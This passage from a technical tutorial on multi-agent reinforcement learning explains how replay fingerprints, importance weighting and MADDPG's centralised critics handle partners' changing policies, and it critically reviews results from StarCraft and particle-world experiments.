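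They also raised the weights to the power $1/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of agents, which replaces the product of the partners' ratios with their geometric mean. This step, described briefly as a normalisation, has a large effect. In the example with four partners, the root alone raises the effective sample from 1.7% to 85%. But the reweighted data then describe partners that each choose milk 16% of the time, not the true 50%, because the root reduces the variance by removing most of the correction. The experiments therefore tested a heavily damped version of importance sampling, and their modest results don't show how well a less damped version would do. Finally, they divided the weights by a running average of the weights, which keeps the overall learning rate steady and leaves the relative weights within a batch unchanged.

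### Why hidden information breaks the correction

The weighted loss is mathematically sound when every agent sees the true state, but it is only approximate under partial observability, even without clipping.

In a variant of the breakfast game, agent 2 first puts milk or vodka behind a screen, and agent 1 then chooses its food while agent 2 waits. Waiting is agent 2's only option at the second step, so its probability is 1 under every policy and its importance weight there is also 1. Agent 1's estimate for cereal, from data collected at $q = 0.1$, therefore stays at 0.3, although cereal is now worth 1.5. The weights of 5 and 0.56 apply only to the first step, before agent 1 chooses.

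The same thing happens in any task where partners' earlier, unseen actions have shaped the present situation. The general equation for agent $i$'s value multiplies the partners' current action probabilities by the probability of the hidden state and the partners' histories, given what agent $i$ has seen. This second factor depends on the partners' earlier policies. Foerster and colleagues considered it intractable and used the one-step ratio as an approximation. Multiplying the ratios from all the earlier steps would correct the error in the example with the screen, but the product would have enormous variance in a long episode. It would also remove an advantage of the method, which is that its weights multiply over agents and not over time.

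### From the partners' policies to two numbers

The other approach keeps all the old data at full weight and tells the learner which partners each sample came from. If agent 1's value function takes $q$ as an input, the values of cereal and pickles are $3q$ and $1 - q$. These formulas stay the same when agent 2 changes, so a sample from $q = 0.1$ remains correct for $q = 0.1$.

This idea comes from hyper-Q learning, which Tesauro proposed in 2003 in *Extending Q-Learning to General Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*. A hyper-Q learner estimates the other agents' strategies from their observed actions and treats the estimate as part of the state. It also evaluates mixed strategies (probabilities over actions) instead of the single actions that ordinary Q-learning evaluates. Its function $Q(s, y, x)$ gives the value of playing strategy $x$ in state $s$ when the others play $y$.

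Tesauro argued that such a learner should converge if the opponent's strategy changes by a fixed rule that depends only on the current state and strategies. The pair $(s, y)$ then behaves like the state of an ordinary single-agent problem. The argument fails if the opponent has hidden memory, such as its own table of Q-values. In rock-paper-scissors, where equilibrium play earns zero on average, hyper-Q still earned a positive average reward against both kinds of opponent.

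The method needs a large table. Tesauro divided each player's possible strategies into a grid of 325 points, so a two-player game with three actions and no states needed 325² = 105,625 entries. A second opponent would raise that to about 34 million. Tesauro conceded that the method "scales badly" with a grid. Neural network policies make the problem worse, since fully describing a partner's policy would require all of its network's parameters.

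Foerster and colleagues observed that the learner needs to handle only the partner policies in its buffer, not every policy its partners could have. Training produced these policies one after another, so they lie along a single path through the space of possible policies, however many parameters the partners' networks have. A sample's position along that path is enough to identify the policy it came from.

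They called the numbers that do this a fingerprint, and used the training iteration and the exploration rate. The agent's input changes from its observation $o$ to $(o, \epsilon, e)$, where $\epsilon$ is the exploration rate and $e$ is the iteration at which the step took place. Each stored step keeps its original fingerprint, and an agent uses the current one when choosing an action.

A good fingerprint should be related to the values the agent is trying to learn, and it should change smoothly so that the network can generalise between neighbouring stages of training. The exploration rate usually meets both conditions, because it falls on a smooth schedule while the team improves. The iteration number also changes smoothly, but once the policies stop changing late in training, the network has to learn that many different iteration numbers correspond to the same policies.

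Fingerprints also need less information than importance weights. Amato notes that methods for improving multi-agent replay, including these two, typically assume centralised training. Importance weights require it because the program has to evaluate every partner's current policy on old data. But agents that follow a common schedule can each work out the fingerprint's iteration number and exploration rate on their own.

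### The StarCraft experiments

Foerster and colleagues tested both methods on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with three marines against three and five against five. A separate agent controlled each marine. Each agent saw only nearby units, with their distance, relative position, health and weapon cooldown, and could move, attack a particular enemy, stop or do nothing. The game's built-in AI controlled the enemy marines and attacked constantly. The team's reward was the damage it inflicted plus its remaining health at the end. To do well, the marines had to position themselves together and concentrate their fire.

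Training lasted 2,500 episodes. The exploration rate fell linearly from 1.0 to 0.02 over the first 1,500 and then stayed there. Each method ran with both a feed-forward network, which saw only the current observation, and a recurrent network, which carried a memory through the episode.

| Method added to ordinary replay | Feed-forward networks | Recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | Small gain | No gain |
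| Fingerprint | Large gain | No gain in 3 against 3; clear gain in 5 against 5 |
| Both | No better than the fingerprint alone | No better than the fingerprint alone |

The importance weights worked worst late in training, when policies were nearly deterministic. Suppose agent 2 used to prefer vodka and choose milk 5% of the time, and now chooses milk 99% of the time. Vodka's weight is about 0.01 and milk's is 19.8, so 95% of the samples count for almost nothing, and the effective sample size is about 5% of the total. In StarCraft, too, most weights became tiny as exploration faded, and a few experiences dominated. Foerster and colleagues suggest that the weights would vary less in tasks that allow more exploration. A fingerprint avoids this problem because each old sample keeps its full weight, and the network can use whatever it learns from that sample that also applies to other stages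 of training.

The original paper reports that importance sampling "slightly outperforms" ordinary replay in StarCraft, and only with feed-forward networks. The fingerprint made a much larger difference. Later accounts sometimes give the weights too much credit. Papoudakis and colleagues, for example, write in their survey that importance sampling gave "significantly better performance" in StarCraft.

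To check that the network was using the fingerprint, Foerster and colleagues fixed the opening observation and varied only the exploration rate in the network's input. The estimated value changed smoothly and was highest at the low rates typical of late training, when the team played well. Anyone who adds a fingerprint can run this check in minutes. If the estimates do not change, the network is not using the extra inputs.

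Recurrent networks had less to gain because they could partly infer the stage of training from the episode itself. Over 20 actions, an ally with an exploration rate of 0.5, early in training, makes about ten random choices, while an ally at 0.02, late in training, usually makes none. A network with memory can detect this difference, but a feed-forward network has input from only a single moment, when a random action and a deliberate one can look the same. Foerster and colleagues confirmed that the recurrent network did detect it by fitting a linear model to predict the exploration rate from the network's internal state halfway through each episode. The predictions were reasonably accurate even when the network had trained without a fingerprint, and better when it had trained with one.

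These results come from one game with two team sizes, and the bands in the plots cover one standard deviation of the mean, about half the width of the usual 95% interval. The large gain for feed-forward networks is convincing enough, but the smaller differences between methods are less certain. The findings about recurrent networks may also not hold outside StarCraft. In a task where agents cannot see most of their partners' actions, a recurrent network could infer much less about the stage of training from its memory.

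### Where the fingerprint fails

An agent always acts with the newest fingerprint, but its buffer may hold thousands of samples from earlier iterations and almost none from the current one, so its current estimates are extrapolations from the recent past. Suppose the buffer shows that cereal is worth 0.3 at iteration 1,000 and 1.5 at iteration 2,000. A network that has fitted a straight line to these values will predict 2.7 at iteration 3,000. That is right if $q$ has kept rising and reached 0.9, but if agent 2 stopped changing at iteration 2,000, cereal is still worth 1.5. Real networks are more flexible than a straight line and constantly receive new samples, which limits the error while partners change gradually. After an abrupt change, an agent with a fingerprint has to wait for new data, just as an agent without one does.

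The exploration rate marks only changes that follow the exploration schedule. In the StarCraft runs it stayed at 0.02 for the last 1,000 episodes, so only the iteration number could distinguish one late policy from another. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some indication of how much agents keep learning when exploration is constant. It applied a statistical test that can give false positives on non-stationary data. With DQN agents on a shared exploration schedule, the test gave false positives in all 200 cases. Leaving out the early period, when exploration was falling, cut the rate to 1.5%. But when exploration was constant from the start, the rate was 44% for DQN agents and 23.5% for agents with simple tables. The DQN figure varied widely between random seeds, so its exact size means little, but the agents were clearly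 drifting for reasons that an exploration rate cannot record.

Partners from outside the training run have no fingerprint. After training, an agent normally keeps the final iteration number and exploration rate as fixed inputs, which amounts to assuming that its partners are the ones it finished training with. If an engineer pairs it with a person or an agent from another laboratory, no value of $e$ is correct. Trying several values and keeping the best may help if the newcomer resembles an earlier version of the old partners.

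A fingerprint that includes the iteration number is unambiguous within one run, because each iteration occurs once, but it can stand for different conventions when data from several runs are pooled. Suppose two runs follow the same schedule, and by iteration 2,000 the agents in the first have settled on cereal with milk and those in the second on pickles with vodka. Milk then appears in half the pooled data. Agent 1 learns that cereal is worth 1.5 and pickles 0.5, so it chooses cereal and earns nothing with the partner from the second run. Adding a run number to the fingerprint fixes this for the data in the buffer but does not help with a partner from a third run.

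A label based on behaviour would carry over better. Papoudakis and colleagues describe methods in which a separate network turns observations of another agent into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes it to the policy. Training can favour embeddings that predict that agent's actions and differ between agents. This is closer to Tesauro's original idea than the fingerprint is. An embedding can in principle describe an unfamiliar partner, if the partner behaves somewhat like those in the training data and the learner has watched it for long enough.

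*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) solves the labelling problem by freezing the co-players. Its method, MAESTRO, chooses both a co-player and a training environment for a learning agent, and prefers pairs with high estimated regret, meaning that the agent falls well short of what it could achieve. These estimates would become outdated if the co-player kept learning, so MAESTRO keeps a population of frozen past co-players, each with its own buffer of environments. Each stored estimate then always refers to the same co-player, although it can still become outdated as the learning agent improves.

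### What has replaced them

Fingerprints remain standard teaching material. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends storing the training iteration, exploration rate or policy version with each step, and *A Survey on DRL based UAV Communications and Networking* (2025), on drone networks, still presents importance-weighted replay and hyper-Q learning. Fingerprints have also clearly worked in radio. In *Spectrum Sharing in Vehicular Networks Based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Ye and Li (2019) used a fingerprint-based DQN to let links between vehicles choose their own channels and transmission power, and the links learned to cooperate without a central controller.

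More recent work on the same problem has moved away from replay. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation*, list the fingerprint method among earlier approaches but do not include it in their comparison. Of the eight algorithms they compare, four learn from replayed data and four from fresh data. The table shows one independent learner of each kind, DQN for replayed data and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for fresh data. PPO is an actor-critic method that limits how far each update moves the policy. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 1 matches a strong reference solution, averaged over nine road layouts.

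| Agents | Independent DQN, with replay | Independent PPO, fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

The gap grows as it would if stale data did more harm in larger teams, and Wang and colleagues name replay as one likely cause. But the two algorithms differ in many other ways, and PPO collected 10 million steps of experience against DQN's 1.5 million, in roughly similar computing time. When the 16 agents trained separately on each layout, DQN scored 0.82 and PPO 0.95. DQN's drop to 0.35 therefore came mostly from having to learn one policy for many layouts, since the number of changing partners was the same in both cases. In the simplest task, with four agents and a single decision, all eight algorithms came close to the best possible result, with or without replay. Running DQN with and without a fingerprint on the 16-agent task would show how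 much of the gap is due to stale data.

Learners that do reuse data commonly control its age. Sampling can favour recent steps, as in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, which deals with single agents. *HarnessX* (2026) applies a stricter version to an agent built on a language model, discarding the oldest data first. If the buffer holds 1,000 episodes and each round adds 100, no episode is more than ten rounds old. *HarnessX* also stores the probability of each output when the output enters the buffer, much as Foerster and colleagues did for partners' actions. These probabilities correct for changes in the learner's own policy, so they would not correct for changes in its partners' policies.

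However, older data are sometimes more useful than the newest. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025), again for a single agent, splits the error of a value estimate into two parts. One shrinks when the data are more varied, and the other when the data are closer to what the current policy does, so old data reduce the first but increase the second. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) found a similar trade-off in teams of language models, where mixing data from different stages of training generally improved the results. On a travel-planning task, one of the methods did better with older data, probably because its training had collapsed midway and the earlier samples were of higher quality. A buffer that strictly favours recent experience would have discarded those samples first.

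For an independent Q-learner with a replay buffer, the fingerprint is still the easiest method to try, since it adds two inputs and needs no access to the other agents. If the training program can record every agent's actions, it can also give those actions directly to a critic, as MADDPG does.

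## Giving the critic every agent's action: MADDPG

A fingerprint indicates roughly when a sample was collected, and so which version of the learner's partners produced it. A centralised critic has more direct information because its input includes the partners' actions. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), an algorithm built around such a critic. It can train teams, opponents and mixtures of the two.

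### What the extra input makes stationary

The main argument for the method is one line of probability:

$$P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n) = P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}) = P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}, \pi_1', \dots, \pi_n')$$

Given the state and every agent's action, the next state does not depend on the policies that produced those actions. At the junction, robot 1 got across less often once robot 2 had learned to enter more often. A critic that also receives robot 2's action can learn the two cases separately. Moving forward succeeds when robot 2 stays out and fails when it enters. Further training of robot 2 changes how often each case occurs but does not change the outcome in either case. Similarly, in the breakfast game, cereal with milk gives a reward of 3 regardless of the probability of milk.

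The equation follows from the definition of a Markov game, but it conditions on the true state, while the critic receives some information $\mathbf{x}$, which in the simplest case is just every agent's current observation. In the version of the breakfast game where agent 2 hides a drink behind a screen before agent 1 chooses its food, $\mathbf{x}$ includes the drink if agent 2 can still see it. If neither agent can see it, cereal is worth $3q$ again, and this value changes with agent 2's policy.

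The equation also covers only one step, whereas a critic estimates the whole return. Suppose the pair plays two rounds with $\gamma = 0.9$ and gets cereal with milk in round one. If both agents then choose at random, the second round is worth 1 on average, and the total is 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9. If each agent picks its half of the best pair with probability 0.9, the second round is worth 0.81 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.44 on average, and the total is 5.196. The first-round state and joint action are the same, but the correct value is a third higher because the agents behave differently afterwards.

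The error would do little harm here, since every first-round breakfast gains the same 1.296, so their order doesn't change. But suppose cereal with milk ends the episode, so it is always worth 3, while pickles with vodka leads to a second round. Pickles with vodka is then worth 1.9 if the agents play the second round randomly and 3.196 if they play it well. The better opening therefore changes as they learn, and a critic trained on the early policies would rank the two in the wrong order.

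*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out that both kinds of critic estimate the value of the current policies, so both go partly out of date whenever the policies change. It adds that centralised critics should still cope better in teams of moderate size, because their training targets are less noisy. Other accounts make stronger claims, which hold for the one-step dynamics but not for the values that the critic has to learn. Papoudakis and colleagues write that each agent "perceives the environment as stationary", and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that centralised training "resolves non-stationarity during training".

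### The algorithm

MADDPG extends DDPG, a single-agent method for continuous actions such as the torque on a motor. DDPG's actor is deterministic, meaning it outputs one action instead of a probability for each. In MADDPG, agent $i$ has an actor $\mu_i(o_i)$, which receives only that agent's observation, and a critic $Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, which receives every agent's action. Each agent has its own critic, so the agents can have different or even opposed rewards.

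During play, each agent adds random noise to its actor's output in order to explore. The program stores all the observations, actions and rewards in a replay buffer, which held a million steps in the original experiments. After every 100 new steps it draws a random batch for each agent and computes a target for that agent's critic:

$$y = r_i + \gamma\, \bar Q_i(\mathbf{x}', a_1', \dots, a_n'), \qquad a_k' = \bar\mu_k(o_k')$$

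The bars mark target networks, and the primes mark the next time step. Training adjusts the critic's parameters to reduce the squared difference between $Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_n)$ and $y$.

This target makes replay safer than it was for independent learners. The stored reward and next observation remain valid for the stored joint action, and the program recalculates the rest of the target using recent policies. In the two-round game, a stored sample of cereal with milk gets a target near 3.9 early in training and near 5.2 later, once the critic has learned that the second round goes better.

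The published pseudocode mistakenly gives the target actors the current observation $o_k$ instead of the next one. The code for this step in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* correctly uses the next observation.

The target is also the reason MADDPG needs access to the other agents' policies, since computing it requires the actions they would take next. Maisonhaute and colleagues point out that this requirement comes from MADDPG's particular critic and that COMA does not share it, although Lowe and colleagues present it as a feature of centralised critics. COMA learns from fresh data, so the recorded next actions already come from the current policies.

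The actor's update uses the critic's slope:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J \approx \frac{1}{B} \sum_{j=1}^{B} \nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i^j)\; \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(\mathbf{x}^j, a_1^j, \dots, a_i, \dots, a_n^j)\Big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i^j)}$$

Here $B$ is the batch size and $\theta_i$ are the actor's parameters. The second factor shows which way to move the action to raise its estimated value, and the first shows how to change the parameters to move the action that way.

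For example, in a continuous version of the breakfast game, agent 1 fills a share $c$ of the bowl with cereal and the rest with pickles, agent 2 fills a share $m$ of the glass with milk and the rest with vodka, and the reward is $3cm + (1-c)(1-m)$. The slope of the reward with respect to $c$ is $4m - 1$. If $m$ is 0.5, the slope is +1, and a step size of 0.1 takes $c$ from 0.5 to 0.6. The slope changes sign at $m = 1/4$, which is also the point above which cereal is better than pickles in the original game.

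Finally, each update moves the target networks a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the current ones. The original experiments used $\tau = 0.01$, which closes half of any gap in 69 updates. DQN instead keeps its target network fixed between periodic copies of the current network.

### Learning what the others will do

If the other agents' policies are unavailable, each agent can learn a model of them. Agent $i$'s model of agent $j$, written $\hat\mu_i^j$, learns to predict $j$'s actions from $j$'s observations by minimising

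$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \hat\mu_i^j(a_j \mid o_j) + \lambda H(\hat\mu_i^j)\big]$$

The entropy $H$ is larger when the predictions are less certain, so including it with a small weight $\lambda$ (0.001 in the experiments) discourages overconfidence. Before each critic update, the model takes one gradient step on the latest samples. Its predictions then replace the real policies in the critic's target.

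Lowe and colleagues tested this in a task where a speaker has to direct a listener. The speaker's model of the listener remained rather inaccurate, but the success rate was the same as with the true policies, and learning was not much slower. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single task with two agents. A team of ten would need 90 such models, since each agent would model nine others.

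With these models, an agent does not need to know the other agents' policies, but it still needs their observations, which are inputs to both the models and the critic. Lowe and colleagues do not consider this requirement very restrictive, because a simulator can usually provide everything. But a company could not use the method to train against a competitor's live trading program, because it cannot see the program's inputs.

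### The argument about gradient noise

Lowe and colleagues' second reason for centralised critics is that ordinary policy gradients get noisier as agents are added. In their Proposition 1, $N$ agents each choose 0 or 1 with probability 0.5 and receive a reward of 1 if they all choose the same number. The proposition states that the probability of a single-sample gradient estimate pointing in the right direction is proportional to $0.5^N$.

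This is wrong as printed. If agent $i$ chooses 1 with probability $\theta_i$, the expected reward is $\prod_i \theta_i + \prod_i (1-\theta_i)$. When every $\theta_i$ is 0.5, the derivative with respect to any $\theta_i$ is $0.5^{N-1} - 0.5^{N-1} = 0$. All ones and all zeros are equally good, so a gradient estimate has no correct direction at this point.

The proof in the appendix starts from the same reward but switches partway to one that is nonzero only if all the agents choose 1. With that reward the result holds. The true gradient is $0.5^{N-1}$ for every agent, and a single sample is zero unless everyone chooses 1, which happens with probability $0.5^N$. (The proof drops a factor of 2 from the gradient, which does not affect its sign.) Two agents get a useful sample in one episode out of four, and ten agents in one out of 1,024. The other samples are zero rather than pointing the wrong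 way, so the agents learn nothing from them.

Even in this form, the example illustrates little that is specific to multi-agent learning. A single agent that had to set ten switches correctly would face the same odds, because the difficulty comes from a rare reward. A centralised critic also wouldn't help if it only replaced the return in the ordinary policy gradient. In a one-step game, a perfect critic's value for each joint action is the reward, so the gradient samples would be identical.

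### The particle-world experiments

The evidence for MADDPG therefore comes mainly from its experiments, which used a simple two-dimensional world where agents move around landmarks and can sometimes send messages. The most informative comparison is with DDPG agents that learned independently, because their critics lacked the other agents' observations and actions.

One task was the speaker–listener game, in which the target is one of three coloured landmarks. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva later used this game to test their change detector. The table shows results after 25,000 training episodes, with ten random seeds.

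| Algorithm | Average distance from target | Target reached |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 0.133 | 84.0% |
| DDPG | 0.456 | 32.0% |
| DQN | 0.754 | 24.8% |
| TRPO | 1.573 | 20.6% |
| Actor-critic | 2.071 | 17.2% |
| REINFORCE | 3.333 | 13.6% |

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) is a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. None of the independent methods beat random guessing, in which a listener ignores the speaker and goes to the right landmark a third of the time. The DDPG speaker sent the same message every time, and its listener moved to the middle of the landmarks.

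Lowe and colleagues suggest that the independent learners lacked a consistent signal, because a speaker that names the right colour still loses reward if the listener goes the wrong way. Ordinary policy gradients could learn the task when the listener only had to reproduce the speaker's observation in a single step, or when the starting positions were fixed and evenly spaced. This fits their explanation, but it also means that the gap between 84% and 32% reflects more than non-stationarity. The critic's extra input also helps it tell a bad message from a bad response to a good message.

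The benefit was smaller in cooperative navigation, where agents have to cover all the landmarks without colliding. With three agents, MADDPG had 44% fewer collisions per episode than DDPG (0.209 against 0.375). With six, it had 14% fewer (1.366 against 1.585), and the two methods' average distances from the landmarks were almost identical.

In the predator–prey task, three predators chase faster prey. The table gives the average number of times the predators touched the prey per episode.

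| Predators | Prey | Prey 30% faster | Prey twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | DDPG | 16.1 | 0.405 |
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 11.0 | 0.202 |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 10.3 | 0.298 |
| DDPG | DDPG | 9.4 | 0.321 |

Lowe and colleagues highlight the contrast between 16.1 and 10.3, but that comparison changes both the predators and the prey. Against DDPG prey, switching the predators from DDPG to MADDPG raised the score from 9.4 to 16.1. Against MADDPG prey, the same switch raised it only from 10.3 to 11.0. When those prey were twice as fast, it lowered the score from 0.298 to 0.202. These results come from three seeds and the table has no error bars, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

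### Old actions in the actor's update

In the actor's update, agent $i$'s own action comes from its current policy, but the other agents' actions come from the replay buffer. This brings back the stale-data problem that the critic was supposed to solve.

Suppose again that agent 2 has moved steadily towards milk, with $m$ rising from 0.1 to 0.3, so that the buffer average is 0.2, and that agent 1's critic gives the correct reward for every breakfast. Averaged over the buffer, the slope $4m - 1$ is −0.2, so agent 1 moves towards pickles. At agent 2's current $m$ of 0.3, the slope is +0.2, so agent 1 should move towards cereal. An independent learner with a replay buffer made the same mistake because its values were wrong, whereas agent 1 makes it because its actor applies correct values to agent 2's past actions instead of its current policy.

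Wei, Wicke and colleagues (2018), in *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning*, showed that averaging over replayed actions can lead MADDPG to a shadowed equilibrium, because an action that does tolerably well with many partner actions earns a higher average reward than one that does very well with only a few. The reward in their test game has a broad peak of 0 and a narrow peak of 10. *3DPG* (2022) adds that random exploratory actions in the replay buffer have the same effect. If partners keep exploring, agents adapt to behaviour that their partners will not show after training.

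The repair is to run every agent's current actor on the stored observations and use those actions instead. Since training is centralised, this costs little. Peng, Rashid and colleagues (2020), in *FACMAC*, made the change as part of what they call a centralised policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \boldsymbol\mu\; \nabla_{\boldsymbol\mu} Q(\mathbf{h}, \mu_1(h_1), \dots, \mu_n(h_n), s)\big]$$

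The first test of the new gradient was a two-agent game with continuous actions, in which the reward rises along a narrow diagonal path and there is a small penalty everywhere else. MADDPG soon got stuck at a poor solution. With the new gradient and no other change, it reliably reached the best one.

Peng and colleagues credit the improvement to both the fresh actions and the joint optimisation of all the actions. But for a differentiable critic, by the chain rule, the joint gradient is the agents' separate gradients combined into one vector, each taken at the partners' current actions. In the continuous breakfast, this gradient is $(4m - 1,\; 4c - 1)$. The improvement therefore comes from the fresh actions. Using them does not guarantee a good outcome, though. From $c = m = 0.2$, both slopes are −0.2, and the pair moves towards pickles and vodka.

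The repair helped in only some of the harder tasks. It clearly improved MADDPG on a StarCraft map with two units against 64 enemies. On MMM2, a more difficult map, MADDPG learned nothing useful with either gradient. The choice of gradient made no difference when two agents controlled a simulated swimming robot.

Another option is to replay recent data more often, which also reduces the age of the partners' actions. Walden, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning*, trained predators for 30,000 episodes of 25 steps and sampled the buffer in a way that favoured new steps. The average replayed step was about 4,000 episodes old, compared with 15,000 under uniform sampling from a full buffer. Rewards were higher than with standard MADDPG, and higher still when a separate, pretrained network inferred the other agents' last actions and passed them to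 the actor. But each method was trained only once. Walden and colleagues also treat the stable order of the methods' running best scores as evidence, although one lucky episode can fix that order for a long time.

### Larger teams

Adding agents increases both the number of critics and the size of each critic's input. Suppose each agent's observation has 20 numbers, its action has five, and each critic's first layer has 64 units. With three agents, the critics' first layers contain 14,400 weights altogether. With 30 agents, they contain 1.44 million, a hundred times as many. In tasks where agents observe each other's positions, adding agents also makes each observation longer.

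Lowe and colleagues suggested restricting each critic to nearby agents, and Jensen and Goppelsroeder (2026) did this with MADDPG-K in *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic*. In cooperative navigation with three to nine agents, critics that saw only the two nearest neighbours did at least as well as critics that saw every agent. The advantage was largest with five agents and then shrank, which Jensen and Goppelsroeder attribute to the growing amount of missing information. The agents left out again become an unseen, changing part of the environment. Choosing agents by distance is sensible when the main risk is a collision, but it would work poorly for a listener whose speaker is far away.

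Iqbal and Sha (2018), in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let the critic learn which agents matter. In their method, MAAC, a network turns each agent's observation and action into a short list of numbers, $e_j$. Agent $i$'s critic combines its own list with a weighted sum of information from the others, where agent $j$'s weight is

$$\alpha_j \propto \exp\big(e_j^{\top} W_k^{\top} W_q\, e_i\big)$$

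The learned matrices $W_q$ and $W_k$ produce a query for agent $i$ and a key for each other agent. The weighted sum has the same length however many agents there are. MAAC also samples all agents' actions from their current policies when it updates the actor.

One of MAAC's test tasks, Rover-Tower, randomly pairs four blind rovers with four towers that can see where the rovers need to go. The critics learned to give most weight to the right tower, although nothing in training identified it. A version of MAAC that weighted all agents equally did poorly here.

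MAAC's larger gains over MADDPG came on a different task, in which agents collect treasure and deliver it to the matching bank. Its normalised reward was 17% higher than MADDPG's with four agents, 98% higher with eight and 208% higher with twelve. The comparison was reasonably fair because both methods used the same underlying learning algorithm, about the same number of parameters and six seeds each. But equal attention weights did about as well as learned ones in the eight-agent version, so selective attention cannot explain much of the gain there. More likely reasons are that MAAC summarises the other agents in a fixed-length input and shares parameters between critics. Independent DDPG also did surprisingly well on this task, while MADDPG did badly, so adding every agent's data to the critic can make it harder to train without providing much useful information.

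FACMAC uses value factorisation. Each agent has a small network that scores its own action, and a mixing network combines the scores into one team value. Q-learning methods such as QMIX require the mixing to be monotonic, meaning that a higher individual score never lowers the team value, so that agents can choose their actions separately. A monotonic critic cannot represent the breakfast game, because cereal is better than pickles when served with milk but worse when served with vodka. FACMAC's critic does not have to be monotonic, because its actors choose the actions.

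In a predator–prey game with six or nine predators, FACMAC's agents chased the prey, while MADDPG's mostly chased each other. FACMAC also learned to win on the StarCraft map MMM2. On the diagonal-path game, standard FACMAC, which has a monotonic critic, got stuck, and only the version with an unrestricted critic found the best solution. But the unrestricted version did worse than the standard one on the harder StarCraft maps. Removing the restriction lets the critic represent more games but can make the critic harder to learn.

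### Discrete actions

MADDPG's actor needs the critic's slope with respect to the action, and discrete actions do not have one. In the original breakfast game, nothing lies between pickles and cereal. Lowe and colleagues dealt with this by using the Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces a discrete choice with a smooth approximation. The actor gives each action a score $\zeta_k$, the program adds random noise $g_k$ from a Gumbel distribution, and the approximate choice is

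$$x_k = \frac{\exp((\zeta_k + g_k)/\tau_G)}{\sum_l \exp((\zeta_l + g_l)/\tau_G)}$$

At a low temperature $\tau_G$, nearly all the weight goes to the highest noisy score, while at a high temperature the weights are almost equal. MADDPG uses a "straight-through" version, in which the agent takes the discrete action with the highest noisy score, but the program calculates the gradient as if the agent had taken the smooth one. The gradient is biased because it belongs to an action that the agent did not take.

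Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but makes the gradient almost zero most of the time and very large near a tie. With two actions whose noisy scores are 1 and 0, the slope of the first action's weight with respect to its score is 0.20 at a temperature of 1 and 0.0005 at 0.1. If the scores are tied, the slopes are 0.25 and 2.5.

Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht compared the usual estimator, at a temperature of 1, with four alternatives in *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG* (2023), using nine cooperative grid-world tasks and five seeds each. The best was the Gapped Straight-Through estimator, which replaces the random noise with fixed adjustments that put the chosen action's score clearly above the rest. On a warehouse task with four robots, it raised the best average return by 55%, from 2.68 to 4.16. It made no significant difference on the easiest tasks. The estimation step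 took about 2.5 times as long, but it is only one part of each update.

The comparison slightly favours the alternatives, since Tilbury and colleagues tuned the alternatives' settings but left the usual estimator at its default. Tuning the temperature alone raised the warehouse result to 3.18, though with wide margins of error. Gradually lowering the temperature during training gave 2.23. In MADDPG the temperature also controls how much the agents explore, so a schedule chosen for the gradient may not suit exploration.

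### How far MADDPG is still used

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) says that MADDPG is no longer widely used, although many other methods have adopted its centralised critic. It also notes that MADDPG's actors see only the latest observation, which is easy to fix by giving them a memory. Researchers still publish variants, including MADDPG-K and the 2026 work of Walden and colleagues. Textbooks still teach the method, and it remains a common baseline. A new algorithm may beat the 2017 version partly because that version uses stale partner actions in the actor's update, so a fair comparison would include MADDPG with current actions there.

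MADDPG suits a small group of agents with continuous controls, different rewards and a simulator that records all their observations, actions and rewards. For a cooperative team with discrete actions, an ordinary policy gradient with a centralised critic is simpler, because it works with action probabilities and needs neither the critic's slope nor the Gumbel-Softmax. COMA builds on this simpler approach.

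## Working out each agent's contribution: counterfactual baselines and COMA

A centralised critic does not by itself show how much each agent contributed to a shared reward. When both breakfast agents choose at random, the average reward is 1, so after cereal with vodka the ordinary advantage is −1 for both. Agent 2 could have raised the reward by 3 by pouring milk, but agent 1 could have raised it by only 1, by serving pickles.

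Credit assignment gets harder as a team grows. Suppose 101 robots each toss a coin to choose between a route that delivers a parcel and one that does not, and every robot's reward is the total number of parcels delivered. A robot that takes the good route raises the expected total to 0.5 above average, but the other 100 coin tosses give the total a standard deviation of 5. The robot needs about 100 samples of the good route before the standard error of its average reward falls to 0.5, the size of the effect.

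### Comparing with a default action

Wolpert and Tumer (2001) described this as a signal-to-noise problem in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*. They wanted to replace the shared reward with an individual reward that rises only when the team's reward rises and depends as little as possible on what the other agents do. The shared reward meets the first condition but, in a large team, fails the second.

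Their solution subtracts what the team would have earned if agent $i$ had taken a fixed default action $c_i$. Researchers now usually call the result a difference reward:

$$D_i = R(s, \mathbf{a}) - R(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i))$$

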